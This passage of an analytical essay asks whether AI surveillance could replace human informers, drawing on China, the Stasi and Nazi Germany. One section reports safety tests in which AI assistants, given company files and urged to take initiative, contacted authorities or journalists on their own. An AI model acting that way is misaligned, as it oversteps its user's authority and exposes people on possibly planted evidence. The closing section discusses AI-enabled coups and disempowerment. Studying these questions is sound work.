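Many of those who agree do very little. The local reports suggest that *xinxiyuan* supply an average of 0.4 pieces of information each, which means that at least 60 per cent are inactive. Pei puts the inactive share at about 60 per cent, but that assumes each active informer supplied exactly one piece. If they supplied four each, 90 per cent would be inactive. He also says that local authorities pass on only about a quarter of the information, and that about 3 per cent is "enemy intelligence", which covers dissidents, banned religious groups and suspected terrorists. The table combines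 these figures, assuming that the average of 0.4 is for one year, since the reports are annual.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Xinxiyuan* | 9.8 million | 15.4 million |
| Pieces of information a year | 3.9 million | 6.2 million |
| Passed on | 1.0 million | 1.5 million |
| "Enemy intelligence" | 118,000 | 185,000 |

By comparison, Stasi officers in Perleberg met each informer an average of three or four times a year. Most of what the *xinxiyuan* report is closer to opinion research than to denunciation. About 70 per cent concerns problems such as unemployment and house prices, and 20 to 30 per cent reactions to government policy and major events. Pei believes the party uses these reports for "preventive repression", or stopping protests before they start. The party turned to this approach after 1989, when using the army to crush the Tiananmen protests badly damaged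 its reputation.

Some of the information from informers is more specific. In 2008 informers in Miyi, a county in Sichuan, warned the police that middle-school teachers were trying to organise a strike. But the teachers were using the internet, so police who could read their messages might have found out without an informer.

Pei argues that even inactive informers are useful to the party, because people who know there are so many will distrust their colleagues and find it harder to organise. As in East Germany, this effect depends on people knowing that informers exist, yet Pei also told Rachel Cheung that most Chinese people are unaware of much of the surveillance. The two statements may apply to different people, since activists probably think about informers far more than other citizens do. If so, the network deters potential organisers but has less effect on everyday conversation.

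### How people and machines share the work

China combines informers with digital surveillance most visibly in its treatment of people already on a watch list. Of the two main lists, the police keep one called Key Populations, which has about five million names. These are largely former prisoners, and only 3 per cent of the names are political. Local authorities keep the other, Key Individuals, which includes persistent petitioners, army veterans and members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Pei's estimates of the lists' combined size vary between interviews, but most are around 1 per cent of the population or slightly less.

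When a Key Individual travels to another city, the national database alerts the police there, but somebody still has to find out what the person is doing. Informers may watch him at home. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of parliament, local authorities sometimes assign a team of five to one target. Police combined technical surveillance with informers long before they had facial recognition. In 1994 police in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan, used "technical means" and inside informers to follow a former leader of the Tiananmen protests, then put pressure on his business so that he could not use it to fund politics.

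Everyone else comes under a more general system called grid management. Pei writes in *Grid Management* that on paper the authorities have divided the country into more than a million grids, usually with about 1,000 residents each. A paid attendant is supposed to patrol each grid with a smartphone and report anything from rubbish to signs of unrest. During the Covid pandemic, attendants helped to enforce lockdowns, and the authorities used phone data to control who could go out. Pei told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, that facial recognition was of little use then because people were indoors.

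China also has two large camera programmes, and Pei explains how they differ in *‘The Sentinel State’*, Kuo's interview for The Diplomat. The police have run Skynet in the cities since the mid-2000s. Sharp Eyes began in 2016 and covers much of the countryside. The political-legal committees oversee it, and local governments, businesses and housing estates pay for many of its cameras.

In Pei's account, the police use technology to follow people in public and online, and rely on informers to learn what people say in private. He stresses that targets can easily defeat the equipment by wearing a mask, wrapping a phone in foil or turning up the television to drown out a microphone.

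The protests against the Covid lockdowns in November 2022 suggest that evasion is harder than this. Many protesters covered their faces but took their phones with them, and the police used location data to find them. A protester has to defeat every device at once, because the police need only one to work. The division of labour is also less neat than Pei makes it sound. If the Shaanxi figures are typical, 40 per cent of police informers were watching stations, malls and similar places, where cameras and phone tracking can now do at least part of the job.

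The protests also surprised the government. Pei says the participants were not on the watch lists, and that the system is poor at detecting threats the police have not already identified. But he suspects that officials knew how angry people were and did not dare tell Xi Jinping, China's leader. If so, more informers or better cameras would not have helped.

### Has technology changed the mix?

Two studies estimate the technology's effects by comparing places. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that people hide what they think of a dictator, so he cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. He can spend money on things that benefit everyone, which won't win over the determined opponents but may keep the others from joining them. If surveillance lets him identify the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

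Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that the central government approved in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had one with changes over the same period in counties that did not. In counties with the system, spending on public security and the number of political prisoners rose, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell.

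The authorities may have installed the system first where they already expected trouble, which is the main reason to doubt these results. Xu tried to rule this out by matching counties with similar histories, and the results held. Some of the extra security spending may have paid for the equipment. The rise in political prisoners is harder to explain that way, and it fits his theory that better information leads to more targeted arrests.

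In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government purchasing contracts and found that police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after an episode of unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. The results were similar.

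They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that normally leads to more protests had a smaller effect in areas where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. Purchases of AI by other public bodies did not have this effect, so the result probably isn't just due to these areas being richer or more modern. But the unrest data come from news reports. If the areas with the most cameras also censored news more effectively, the estimated effect of facial recognition on protests would be too large.

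Beraja and colleagues found that police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards more skilled desk jobs. This is evidence that technology replaced some police labour, though neither study measured whether it replaced informers. Beraja and colleagues also do not believe that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Both studies cover databases, cameras and facial recognition, but not language models, which can process text and speech and so handle material much closer to what informers supply.

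Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave college students in two regions of China different information about how the authorities conducted surveillance. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine their trust in other people. Xu argues that it offends people less because no person intrudes into their private lives. This fits what Lichter and colleagues suspected about the Stasi's electronic surveillance. But the experiment measured students' reactions to information, which may differ from the effects of living under surveillance for years.

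Surveillance technology is not necessarily cheaper than informers. Pei notes that cameras need constant cleaning and upgrading, and that local governments, many of them short of money, cover about 85 per cent of domestic security spending. He expects that a long economic slump would damage the technology first. A slump could also increase the number of people the authorities want to watch, and he thinks the system might be overwhelmed if the watch lists grew from 1 to 2 per cent of the population.

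### Can other governments buy the system?

Pei says that other autocracies can import Chinese equipment but not the Chinese Communist Party. Without a party that reaches into workplaces and neighbourhoods, they could not recruit and direct millions of mostly unpaid informers. In a Foreign Affairs article, Pei calls the Chinese security apparatus "impossible to export". He was more moderate in the interview with Kuo, where he said that importing governments would substantially improve their surveillance.

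*China Is Exporting Its AI Surveillance State*, a Project Syndicate article by Beraja and his co-authors, focuses on exports of the technology. In their study, companies that won a police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. This does not contradict Pei, since a government can buy facial recognition software without gaining informers who listen to private conversations.

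Venezuela is a useful test of Pei's claim that a government cannot buy this kind of informer network from China. Greitens (2020) notes in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports* that Venezuela has bought Chinese surveillance technology, and the authorities already had informants in the ruling party's local organisations when they put down the post-election protests of 2024. Pei is therefore right, but a government may be able to build such a network at home, as East Germany's ruling party did. It is much less clear how far Venezuela's network reached.

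## Could AI surveillance replace denouncers and informers?

Facial recognition and police databases show who someone is and where they have been, but informers mostly reported what people said to one another in private. Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can now summarise, sort and write this kind of material. Informers did several tasks, and how far language models could replace them depends on the task.

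| Task | What people did | What AI systems can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear private speech | Listened as friends, colleagues or relatives | Transcribe speech that a device picks up | Talk out of range of any device the police can reach |
| Recognise what matters | Noticed a remark and knew its context | Sort and summarise text in bulk | A way to find rare opponents without many false alarms |
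| Join closed groups | Used friendships they already had | Run invented people online | A past, a body and somebody to vouch for them |
| Testify | Told the police or a court what they had heard | Supply a searchable recording | Somebody to explain the context |
| Disrupt a group from inside | Spread rumours and steered decisions | Write messages, forge pictures and voices | Influence over people who meet in person |
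| Spread fear | Made people wonder who might report them | Make people wonder what their phones record | Credibility once people see the system fail |

Pei told China Leadership Monitor that nearly all coverage of China's high-tech surveillance is about the hardware the state has bought, and that the technical details are secret. The third column therefore describes the technology in general. Little is known about how much of it political police use for these tasks.

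### The cost of listening to everybody

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where someone went and whom they met, while a detective who is spying also reports what they said. Phones and payment cards had already made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive because people had to listen to conversations and interpret them. Governments could search messages for forbidden words, but this was crude and easy to evade.

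Schneier argued that language models would remove this limit. They can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Police could ask who had talked about a protest in the past month, or whom a man tells his secrets. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) makes an earlier version of the argument. It warns that with only a few examples, a language model may be able to detect political dissent accurately, work that previously took very large numbers of human analysts.

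If each of a country's 80 million people said or wrote 10,000 words a day, that would be about 67 minutes of speech per person at 150 words a minute. Listening to all of it once would take about 11 million people working eight-hour shifts, or one in seven of the population.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to *Models & Pricing* from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If three words make about four tokens, the country produces 1.07 trillion tokens a day. The table gives the cost of processing them at OpenAI's list prices and at a mid-2026 DeepSeek price.

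| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $107,000 | $39 million |
| V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | $0.14 | $149,000 | $55 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $2.1 million | $779 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10.00 | $10.7 million | $3.9 billion |

With the cheapest model, this comes to about 49 cents per person per year. A daily 100-token note on every inhabitant would add only $4,000 a day. A political police force would probably run a model on its own computers, so its costs could be quite different, but they would have to be far higher to become a serious obstacle.

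The calculation leaves out the more expensive steps. If people spoke all these words, live transcription at OpenAI's price of $0.017 a minute would cost about $91 million a day, or $33 billion a year, which is 850 times the cost of processing the text with the cheapest model. A state with its own speech recognition software would probably pay much less, and typed messages need no transcription. But the police must first capture the words, and somebody must then question or arrest the people who said them.

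Published cases of police AI mostly concern surveillance in Schneier's sense. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems used in countries from the United States to China. At least three of them, including Russia's Sfera, identify faces or number plates. These systems are evidence that watching people has become cheap, but they don't show that a state can listen to everybody.

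### Speech that devices miss

Schneier expected microphones to expand spying as cameras had expanded surveillance. He pointed out in 2023 that voice assistants were already listening all the time, although nobody was saving the conversations yet. To spy through these assistants, a government would have to compel the manufacturers to cooperate or break into the devices.

Encryption also prevents police from reading messages by tapping the network. Many messaging apps scramble a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. Police can still seize a phone or infect it with spyware, but they usually have to choose a suspect first. Encryption makes informers more valuable, because an informer inside a group can read every message on his own screen and show it to his handler.

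People can also leave their phones behind. Switching them off may still give something away, because police with location data can look for phones that move towards each other, are switched off, and come on again an hour later while moving apart, which Schneier gives as a sign of a secret meeting. The police could learn this way that two people had met, but they would need one of the two to tell them what was said.

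These gaps are smaller where the state controls the main platforms. According to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), censorship in China covers both the public and private domains and now relies on powerful AI systems.

### Finding opponents among 80 million people

AI systems are good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect and at sorting leads for officers to review. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) accepts this but argues that AI is much less reliable for finding unknown opponents among millions of ordinary people, because of the same base-rate problem that makes most denunciations of rare offences wrong.

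If one person in 10,000 were a real threat, a country of 80 million would have 8,000 such people. A surveillance system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag 7,920 of them, along with about 800,000 other people, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged would be real threats.

The workload depends on whether the software keeps wrongly flagging the same people. If the 800,000 are one fixed list and each name takes ten hours to check, about 4,700 officers could finish it in a year, which is fewer than the pre-war Gestapo's staff. If the software wrongly flagged a different 1 per cent of the population every day, even the Stasi could not have kept up.

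More processing power could change this arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of it can. Police could have a better model reread a month of each flagged person's words, which would cost about $3.2 million at the Astra price. If this second check kept 90 per cent of the real threats and cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people, about 7,100 real threats and 8,000 innocent people would remain, so nearly half of those still flagged would be real threats. But the two checks are not independent because they use the same words, so a crime novelist wrongly flagged by the first model may well be flagged by the second.

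Their more general point is more convincing. Somebody has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the software flags him. A lower threshold misses fewer real threats but flags more innocent people. Officers can review every alert, but then the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. The review may also achieve little, since Sania and colleagues found that users of AI systems often followed the rules so poorly that human oversight became meaningless.

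Grumbling is different because so many people do it. If one person in ten criticised the government in a given month, the same 99 per cent accurate system would flag about 7.9 million people correctly and 720,000 wrongly. The list would be 92 per cent correct but far too long to act on. The Gestapo registered only about 17,000 Treachery Act reports in all of 1937. The state could punish only a selection of the people flagged, though it could keep the other remarks on file and search them when somebody became inconvenient.

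Any arrests would still depend on people. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian points out that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides.

### Coded language and silence

People who know that software is reading their messages change how they write. They invent slang, switch to private chats or say nothing. In the Chinese protests of November 2022, some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without containing a forbidden word. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a model trained on last month's behaviour will always lag behind current behaviour. Language models should cope with new slang better than lists of forbidden words did, because they can use the surrounding text, but there is very little for them to interpret in a blank sheet.

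A bigger problem for an autocrat is that people keep their criticism to themselves. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that concentrating information, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, might become an advantage with AI. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) rejected this view in *Spirals of Delusion*. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that autocrats want both to stop their enemies from organising and to know what people really think, but the more they punish criticism, the less of it they hear. Some therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. Officials also distort the figures they report when their careers depend on them. Software trained on this information will reproduce its errors, and few people in a dictatorship are free to correct them.

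Farrell himself describes the 2022 article as a set of plausible claims. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a similar argument with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company uses to rate how politically sensitive posts are. He reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Giving the model more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had written more openly, improved it a good deal.

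That last result makes the problem look less permanent. General-purpose language models are trained on large amounts of text written in freer countries, so they may already have much of what Yang's model lacked. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, also describes data from democracies as valuable to repressive AI. Current models may therefore recognise dissent better than the one he tested. This needs its own test, and even a better model couldn't detect opinions that people never express.

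In a survey of Chinese social media users, *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to some self-censorship. Their reasons ranged from keeping a post online to avoiding a police summons. A mathematical model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) suggests that better surveillance increases self-censorship. In the model, only people bold enough to accept the punishment keep speaking under perfect surveillance. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer system can inspect internet traffic more deeply. No measurements have yet confirmed this prediction.

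By contrast, Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argue that surveillance gives autocracies an advantage in AI because it produces large datasets that help companies build better surveillance tools, which then collect more data. Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different data. Self-censorship does little harm to facial recognition, since a camera records people's faces whatever they believe, but it does much more harm to software that looks for opinions.

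Not knowing what the public thinks is also not always bad for a ruler. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that repression hides a dictator's true popularity from the opposition as well as from him. People who don't know how many others are angry may hesitate to protest.

A regime could listen in secret to hear honest opinions, but surveillance can't deter people who don't know about it. Using informers involves a similar trade-off, but most people need friends and will keep talking to some of them even when they know there are informers.

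### Personas in the chat group

Police officers have long posed as other people online. Some American police forces have now tried AI personas, which are invented people with biographies and pictures. A language model writes their messages, and one officer can run many of them at once. Voice conversations are cheap. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute ($3 an hour) for its live voice model, plus the cost of any other models and tools it uses.

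Personas suit large chat groups that admit strangers. If one account in 20 were a persona, 79 per cent of groups of 30 strangers would contain at least one. Most published reports on personas describe this sort of contact, which is much easier than joining an underground cell. Unlike a recruited member, a persona has no old friends and can't attend meetings, so a careful group can keep personas out by admitting only people a member knows in person.

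The police might get round this by arresting a member and having software continue his chats, imitating the style of his old messages. The deception would last until somebody insisted on meeting him. The police would also need to have already found one member of the group.

Some kinds of disruption do not require anyone inside the group. Software can produce rumours, forged messages and imitations of a person's voice in any quantity, and governments already drown out independent information with their own material, which Karpa and colleagues call "flooding". But the Stasi needed someone Potsdam's Catholic priests knew in order to play them off against one another. An informer could also argue for a bad plan at a meeting or take charge of the group's money. An AI persona might do these things in a group that exists only online.

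### AI assistants that report their users

In some safety tests, researchers have given AI assistants access to email and the files of an invented company, planted evidence of serious wrongdoing, and told the assistants to take initiative. Some assistants wrote to the authorities or journalists without being asked. Because the tests encouraged independent action, they do not show that assistants report people in everyday use.

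An assistant that did this would resemble a denouncer, except that it would have no quarrel with the accused. It might also have access to things the user had told nobody else. But it would have to rely on the files and messages it had processed, and could not easily tell real evidence from planted evidence. Somebody with a grudge could put a forged document in a colleague's folder to get the software to report that colleague.

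A government would have little reason to wait for an assistant to act on its own, because it could order the company to pass on any conversation about a forbidden subject. The assistant would then serve as a listening device, and the government could collect what people typed into it as easily as their public posts.

### Recordings and witnesses

A recording is more exact than a denouncer's memory or a handler's notes, and police can use it without revealing which member of a group is their informer. They may still want to conceal how they got it, as the Gestapo did with its telephone taps.

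A witness can add what a recording leaves out, such as whether everyone in the room took the remark as a joke. The accused can also claim that a recording is fake, which has become more believable now that software can imitate voices. These problems matter mainly where judges are independent, because a court that convicts whomever the police send it does not need good evidence from a person or a machine.

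### Fear of devices

AI surveillance can deter people who overestimate it, much as unknown informers did. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could watch any inmate at any time. People who believe an algorithm sees everything censor themselves even when nothing is monitoring them.

Visible mistakes and abuses can expose the bluff. In 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anyone who heard of this learned that the codes did not always measure infection. Punishing people openly can also backfire. Karpa and colleagues cite a study of Saudi online activists, which found that they criticised the government less after being imprisoned or tortured, but that anti-government feeling among their followers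 increased.

People can also manage their fear of a device more easily than their fear of a friend, because they can leave a phone in another room but cannot organise anything without talking to others. If Xu's finding that digital surveillance damages trust less holds outside his experiment, a regime that replaced its informers with software would make it easier for its opponents to trust one another when they met.

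### Replacement, fewer informers or more denunciations?

Complete replacement looks the least likely for now. It has gone furthest with public posts, which the police can find without a witness, as the small share of St Petersburg cases that came from citizens' reports suggests. Governments also have a motive to go further because, as Feldstein points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, software causes fewer loyalty problems than informers do. Some of the Gestapo's recruits, for example, used their work for the police to go on meeting old comrades. But suppliers may exaggerate what the software can do, and its operators may tell their superiors what they want to hear. The software also doesn't give the police access to conversations in a room where everybody has left their phone outside.

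AI surveillance could more plausibly let a state use fewer informers and target them better. Most of the Stasi's collaborators watched over a workplace or another assigned area, and much of what they reported would now pass through phones and computers. Software is worst at the work done by the roughly 3,900 who operated directly against suspected opponents. At 20 informers per handler, they would need about 200 handlers, compared with more than 9,000 for the whole network, though these informers take more of a handler's time.

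Software could also help police choose informers. The Stasi needed almost a year to find and recruit "Stephana". Police with access to a group's messages could quickly see who knew everybody, who had fallen out with the leader and who was in debt. They could find an offence to use as pressure. The candidate could still refuse or tell his friends, as many East Germans did.

China has kept millions of informers alongside its cameras, which is some evidence against this outcome. But most of these informers seem to do very little, and Pei's local figures mostly come from before language models were widely available, so they cannot show whether the police will keep recruiting so many.

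Denunciations could increase while the number of informers falls. If each of the FSB's 146,557 calls in 2025 had lasted five minutes, transcribing them would have cost about $12,500 at OpenAI's price. Having a voice model answer them would have cost about $37,000, plus any other models and tools. On a line like Hong Kong's, where nobody replies, a chatbot could ask senders who else was present and exactly what the person they were reporting said. It could also recognise repeated complaints and rank the rest. A regime that once discouraged trivial reports because they wasted officers' time would have less reason to do so.

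Denouncers can use the same tools. With a language model, one person could produce in an afternoon as many denunciations as Anna Korobkova says she wrote in a year, so the number of reports could rise a great deal even if no more people were willing to denounce others.

Reports can still be false even when sorting them takes little work. Hong Kong's housing officials confirmed very few tip-offs even though they could inspect the flats. When someone is accused of making a remark in a kitchen, the police still have only the accuser's word for what was said, but surveillance data can help them check his account. Location records might show that he was nowhere near the kitchen that evening. If he was there, the same records would make his story look more credible, even if he had invented the remark.

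## Would a regime that no longer needed informers be less constrained?

Software may let political police manage with fewer informers, though it cannot yet replace them all. If it ever did, rulers might lose a reason for restraint. Rulers who want to control private life need information that only the population has. People can protect others from punishment by withholding it, which limits how much a ruler can forbid in practice. AI surveillance, the argument goes, would remove this limit by collecting the information without anybody's help.

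Only some kinds of repression depended on informers. The Gestapo needed tips to learn what people said at home, but it could use registers to deport Jews, and the NKVD filled many of its quotas from card indexes. The deportations and quota campaigns killed far more people than the policing of private complaints did. A shortage of informers therefore limited control over everyday life more than it limited mass murder.

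### Why a few denouncers were enough

People could withhold information, and most did, judging by the 17,168 Treachery Act reports of 1937. But Dörner points out that their reluctance did not make the Nazi regime less stable. Even when it was rapidly losing support, it stayed in power until its total military defeat. He concludes that in any future dictatorship, even if large parts of the population refused on moral grounds to report political offences, the cooperation of the rest would be enough, so the only remedy is to prevent the dictatorship or overthrow it.

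Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose ten people hear a remark and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The police need only one report, and the chance that they get at least one is 40 per cent. If half of those who would have reported it change their minds, the chance is still 22 per cent. It drops below 1 per cent only if each listener's chance of reporting is about one in a thousand.

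Dörner's evidence doesn't show that the regime could have managed without denouncers. But no dictatorship has had to try, so people's refusal to denounce others doesn't seem to be a check that rulers need to worry about.

### Where silence protected people

Silence mattered much more to the people the police were looking for. In *Submerged on the Surface*, a history of the Jews who hid in Nazi Berlin, Lutjens estimates that about 6,500 went into hiding and about 1,700 survived. Other estimates of the number who hid range from 5,000 to 7,000. Many fled during a round-up of Jewish factory workers that began on 27 February 1943.

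| When they went into hiding | People | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the round-up | 4,700 | about 800 | 17% |
| Before or after it | 1,800 | about 900 | 50% |
| Total | 6,500 | about 1,700 | 26% |

The division between the two groups is rough because it relies on the testimonies of 425 survivors. Lutjens attributes the difference to preparation, since people who had planned their flight were more likely to have shelter and contacts.

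Between March 1943 and January 1944, the Gestapo probably arrested more than 4,000 Jews in hiding, with the help of Jewish informers and civilian denouncers. The informers, known as "catchers", worked for the Gestapo's Jewish Search Service and betrayed hundreds. One of them caught Ursula Finke, a young dressmaker, but let her go in exchange for a date. When she ran into him again at a station in August 1944, she threw herself under a train to escape him and protect her helpers, but survived, according to EHRI's *Ursula Finke, underground life in Berlin*.

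Museum Blindenwerkstatt Otto Weidt's *Illegal Accomodation* estimates that each Jewish person in hiding depended on up to ten non-Jewish helpers, and sometimes considerably more. Neighbours, shopkeepers and caretakers could also notice a stranger. Charlotte Bamberg hid in a friend's flat after he had bribed the woman at the door with fifty kilograms of flour. Somebody still denounced the household, and Bamberg left before the police returned to raid it. She moved more than a dozen times before the end of the war. Two other men hid in a small factory. The owner of the factory below said nothing until after the war, when he told them he had always suspected Jews were there. Lutjens thinks such silence saved hundreds of lives, though nobody knows the exact number.

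In a simple model, a person in hiding escapes only if nobody reports them. If a hundred people could have reported each person in hiding, and each had a 1.3 per cent chance of doing so, about 27 per cent of those in hiding would have escaped, which is close to the real survival rate. The model leaves out air raids and arrests that involved no denouncer, but it shows how the police could catch most of the people they wanted even if almost everyone kept quiet.

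Dörner's objection and the Berlin evidence are compatible, because silence did not endanger the regime but did save some of its victims. AI could take this protection away. If cameras with facial recognition had found nine in ten of the 1,700 survivors, 170 would have been left, however discreet their neighbours were.

There is less evidence that whole communities protected their members. The clearest case is Kamen's Spanish communities, where the Inquisition was "impotent", and the Gestapo never infiltrated the wartime communists in Thuringia. But Dörner found committed Catholics and communists over-represented among people accused under the Treachery Act. This may mean that close-knit communities gave little protection, or that their members criticised the regime more often and outsiders reported them, at work or in a pub. The files do not show how many remarks stayed within the community,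 so they cannot be used to settle this.

### The Stasi in 1989

A regime that has information about its opponents may still be unable to use it. In June 1989 the Stasi told East Germany's leaders that there were about 160 opposition groups, with some 2,500 active members and a hard core of about 60. At the end of August, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his regional chiefs whether another uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. The Stasi also had informers near the top of the opposition parties that appeared that autumn. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had been an informer, led Democratic Awakening, and another informer, Ibrahim Böhme, helped found the East German Social Democratic Party.

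The events that followed were mostly public. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. In Leipzig, people demonstrated every Monday after prayers at the Church of St Nicholas, so the police knew in advance where the next crowd would gather. On 9 October about 70,000 people came. Thousands of police, soldiers and members of the party's workers' militia stood ready, but local officials held them back after seeing the size of the crowd, and no clear order to attack came from Berlin. Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks. Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost his post nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

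The Stasi had good information about the few thousand activists it had watched for years, but this was of little use against 70,000 marchers, most of whom had never belonged to an opposition group. The leadership could have stopped the march only with a great deal of force, which it was not sure it wanted to use and which Moscow would no longer back. Better surveillance might have warned Mielke earlier, but it would not have solved either problem.

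The Nazi regime also sometimes held back when it knew exactly what someone had said. In 1937 an SS officer reported the novelist Ricarda Huch for saying in private that she despised the German people and that the Jews were much better. The prosecutor in Weimar wanted to charge her, but his superior, according to Dörner, opposed this because she was internationally known and a trial would invite criticism from abroad. But fame did not reliably protect people. Bernhard Lichtenberg, the provost of Berlin's Catholic cathedral, got two years in prison for praying publicly for Jews and camp prisoners, and died on the way to Dachau after his release.

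### Silence compared with refusal

Leipzig suggests that rulers depend more on the people who carry out orders than on the people who supply information. The police can learn of a remark if only one of ten listeners reports it, but to break up a large demonstration they need most of several thousand armed men to obey. They can replace an officer who refuses on an ordinary day, but if many refuse on the same evening, they have no time to find others.

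The two kinds of non-cooperation also carry different risks. A neighbour who says nothing is in little danger, because nobody may ever find out that he knew something. Millions of people can therefore keep quiet, but each protects only the person they might have reported. An officer who refuses an order does so in front of his superiors and may lose his post or his life. This makes refusals rarer, although one commander's refusal can protect a whole crowd.

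Refusal is also an unreliable check. NKVD officers carried out the mass operations of 1937 and 1938, and Gestapo officers pushed forward the murder of the Jews. In both cases the leadership had clear aims. In Leipzig the security forces had reason to doubt that their leaders would support them afterwards, so it is hard to say how much their reluctance would have achieved against a determined government.

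If a regime replaced its informers with software, its human police and soldiers could still refuse orders. Machines that could disperse a crowd would remove that constraint, even if the regime still got all its information from neighbours.

### Grudges, complicity and public opinion

Informers and denouncers also caused problems for rulers, and software would remove some of these. People denounced others over private grudges, which sent the police after people who were no danger to the state. In the hypothetical town described earlier, joining the underground was 40 times as dangerous as staying out. If software found the same share of members but wrongly flagged only a tenth as many other people, joining would be 400 times as dangerous as staying out. Innocent people would be safer, and the regime's threat to its opponents would be more credible.

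Some people would also lose a way to get the state's help. Soviet peasants denounced farm chairmen they could not challenge in any other way, and Frau Hof went to the police about her violent husband. An official with access to the system could still act on a grudge by looking up a rival or a former wife.

A regime without informers would also have fewer accomplices, but it would probably lose little loyalty as a result. Someone who has secretly reported on his friends has reason to fear a change of government, which may open the files, and therefore has reason to support the regime. Yet East Germany's many registered collaborators made no serious attempt to save the ruling party in 1989.

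Rulers who no longer needed informers might miss the contact with public opinion that informers gave them. Software that reads messages could collect much of what China's *xinxiyuan* (informants) report about the public mood, but it would miss whatever people had learned not to write. Rulers can also reject bad news from any source. The SD, the intelligence service of the SS, compiled regular reports on the public mood in wartime Germany. Leading Nazis complained that the reports were defeatist, and the series ended in the summer of 1944, when the leadership arguably needed it most.

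A regime with full information could still choose to ignore some complaints. In November 1943 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, told party officials in Kassel not to take grumbling too seriously, because people needed to let off steam. He had earlier called grumbling the "bowel movement of the soul". The courts were less tolerant. In 1942 a chemical worker in Halle quoted the phrase and added that people who grumbled were arrested all the same, a remark that contributed to his sentence of two and a half years in prison. A ruler who could tell harmless grumblers from organisers might leave more of the grumblers alone, as Xu's theory of targeted repression would predict, but could also keep their remarks on file for later use.

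### What writers on AI and power assume

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version of the wider argument, argues that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people for taxes, labour and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs human security forces, who can refuse orders, and it cannot antagonise them or their families too much. AI could weaken both constraints, and it could also let a state stop protests before they had any effect. The paper's account does not include informers and is mainly about the people who enforce orders and pay for the state. The history also suggests that states depend more on these people than on informers.

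*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator whose AI systems carry out key functions of the state at his command, and warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. It cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who argue that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them and would then need hardly any human support to seize power.

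These arguments are plausible about machines that can do a soldier's job, but some of their historical assumptions are too optimistic. Kulveit and colleagues write that because even the worst systems depended on people, people kept some influence over them, and the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Nazi Germany depended on millions of workers and conscripts, yet foreign armies ended it. The Soviet Union needed its workers just as much, but this did not stop the NKVD from shooting hundreds of thousands of people, and the state lasted another half-century.

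Dependence on people may still have made a difference. Kulveit and colleagues observe that its effect is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a state without it. The closest comparison they offer is with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and need less tax from their citizens. They note that these governments use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, so even these rulers still need people. *Position* (2026), which uses the comparison to argue for a tax on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens without giving them much say. The comparison is better evidence that citizens of such states lose political influence than that they lose basic welfare.

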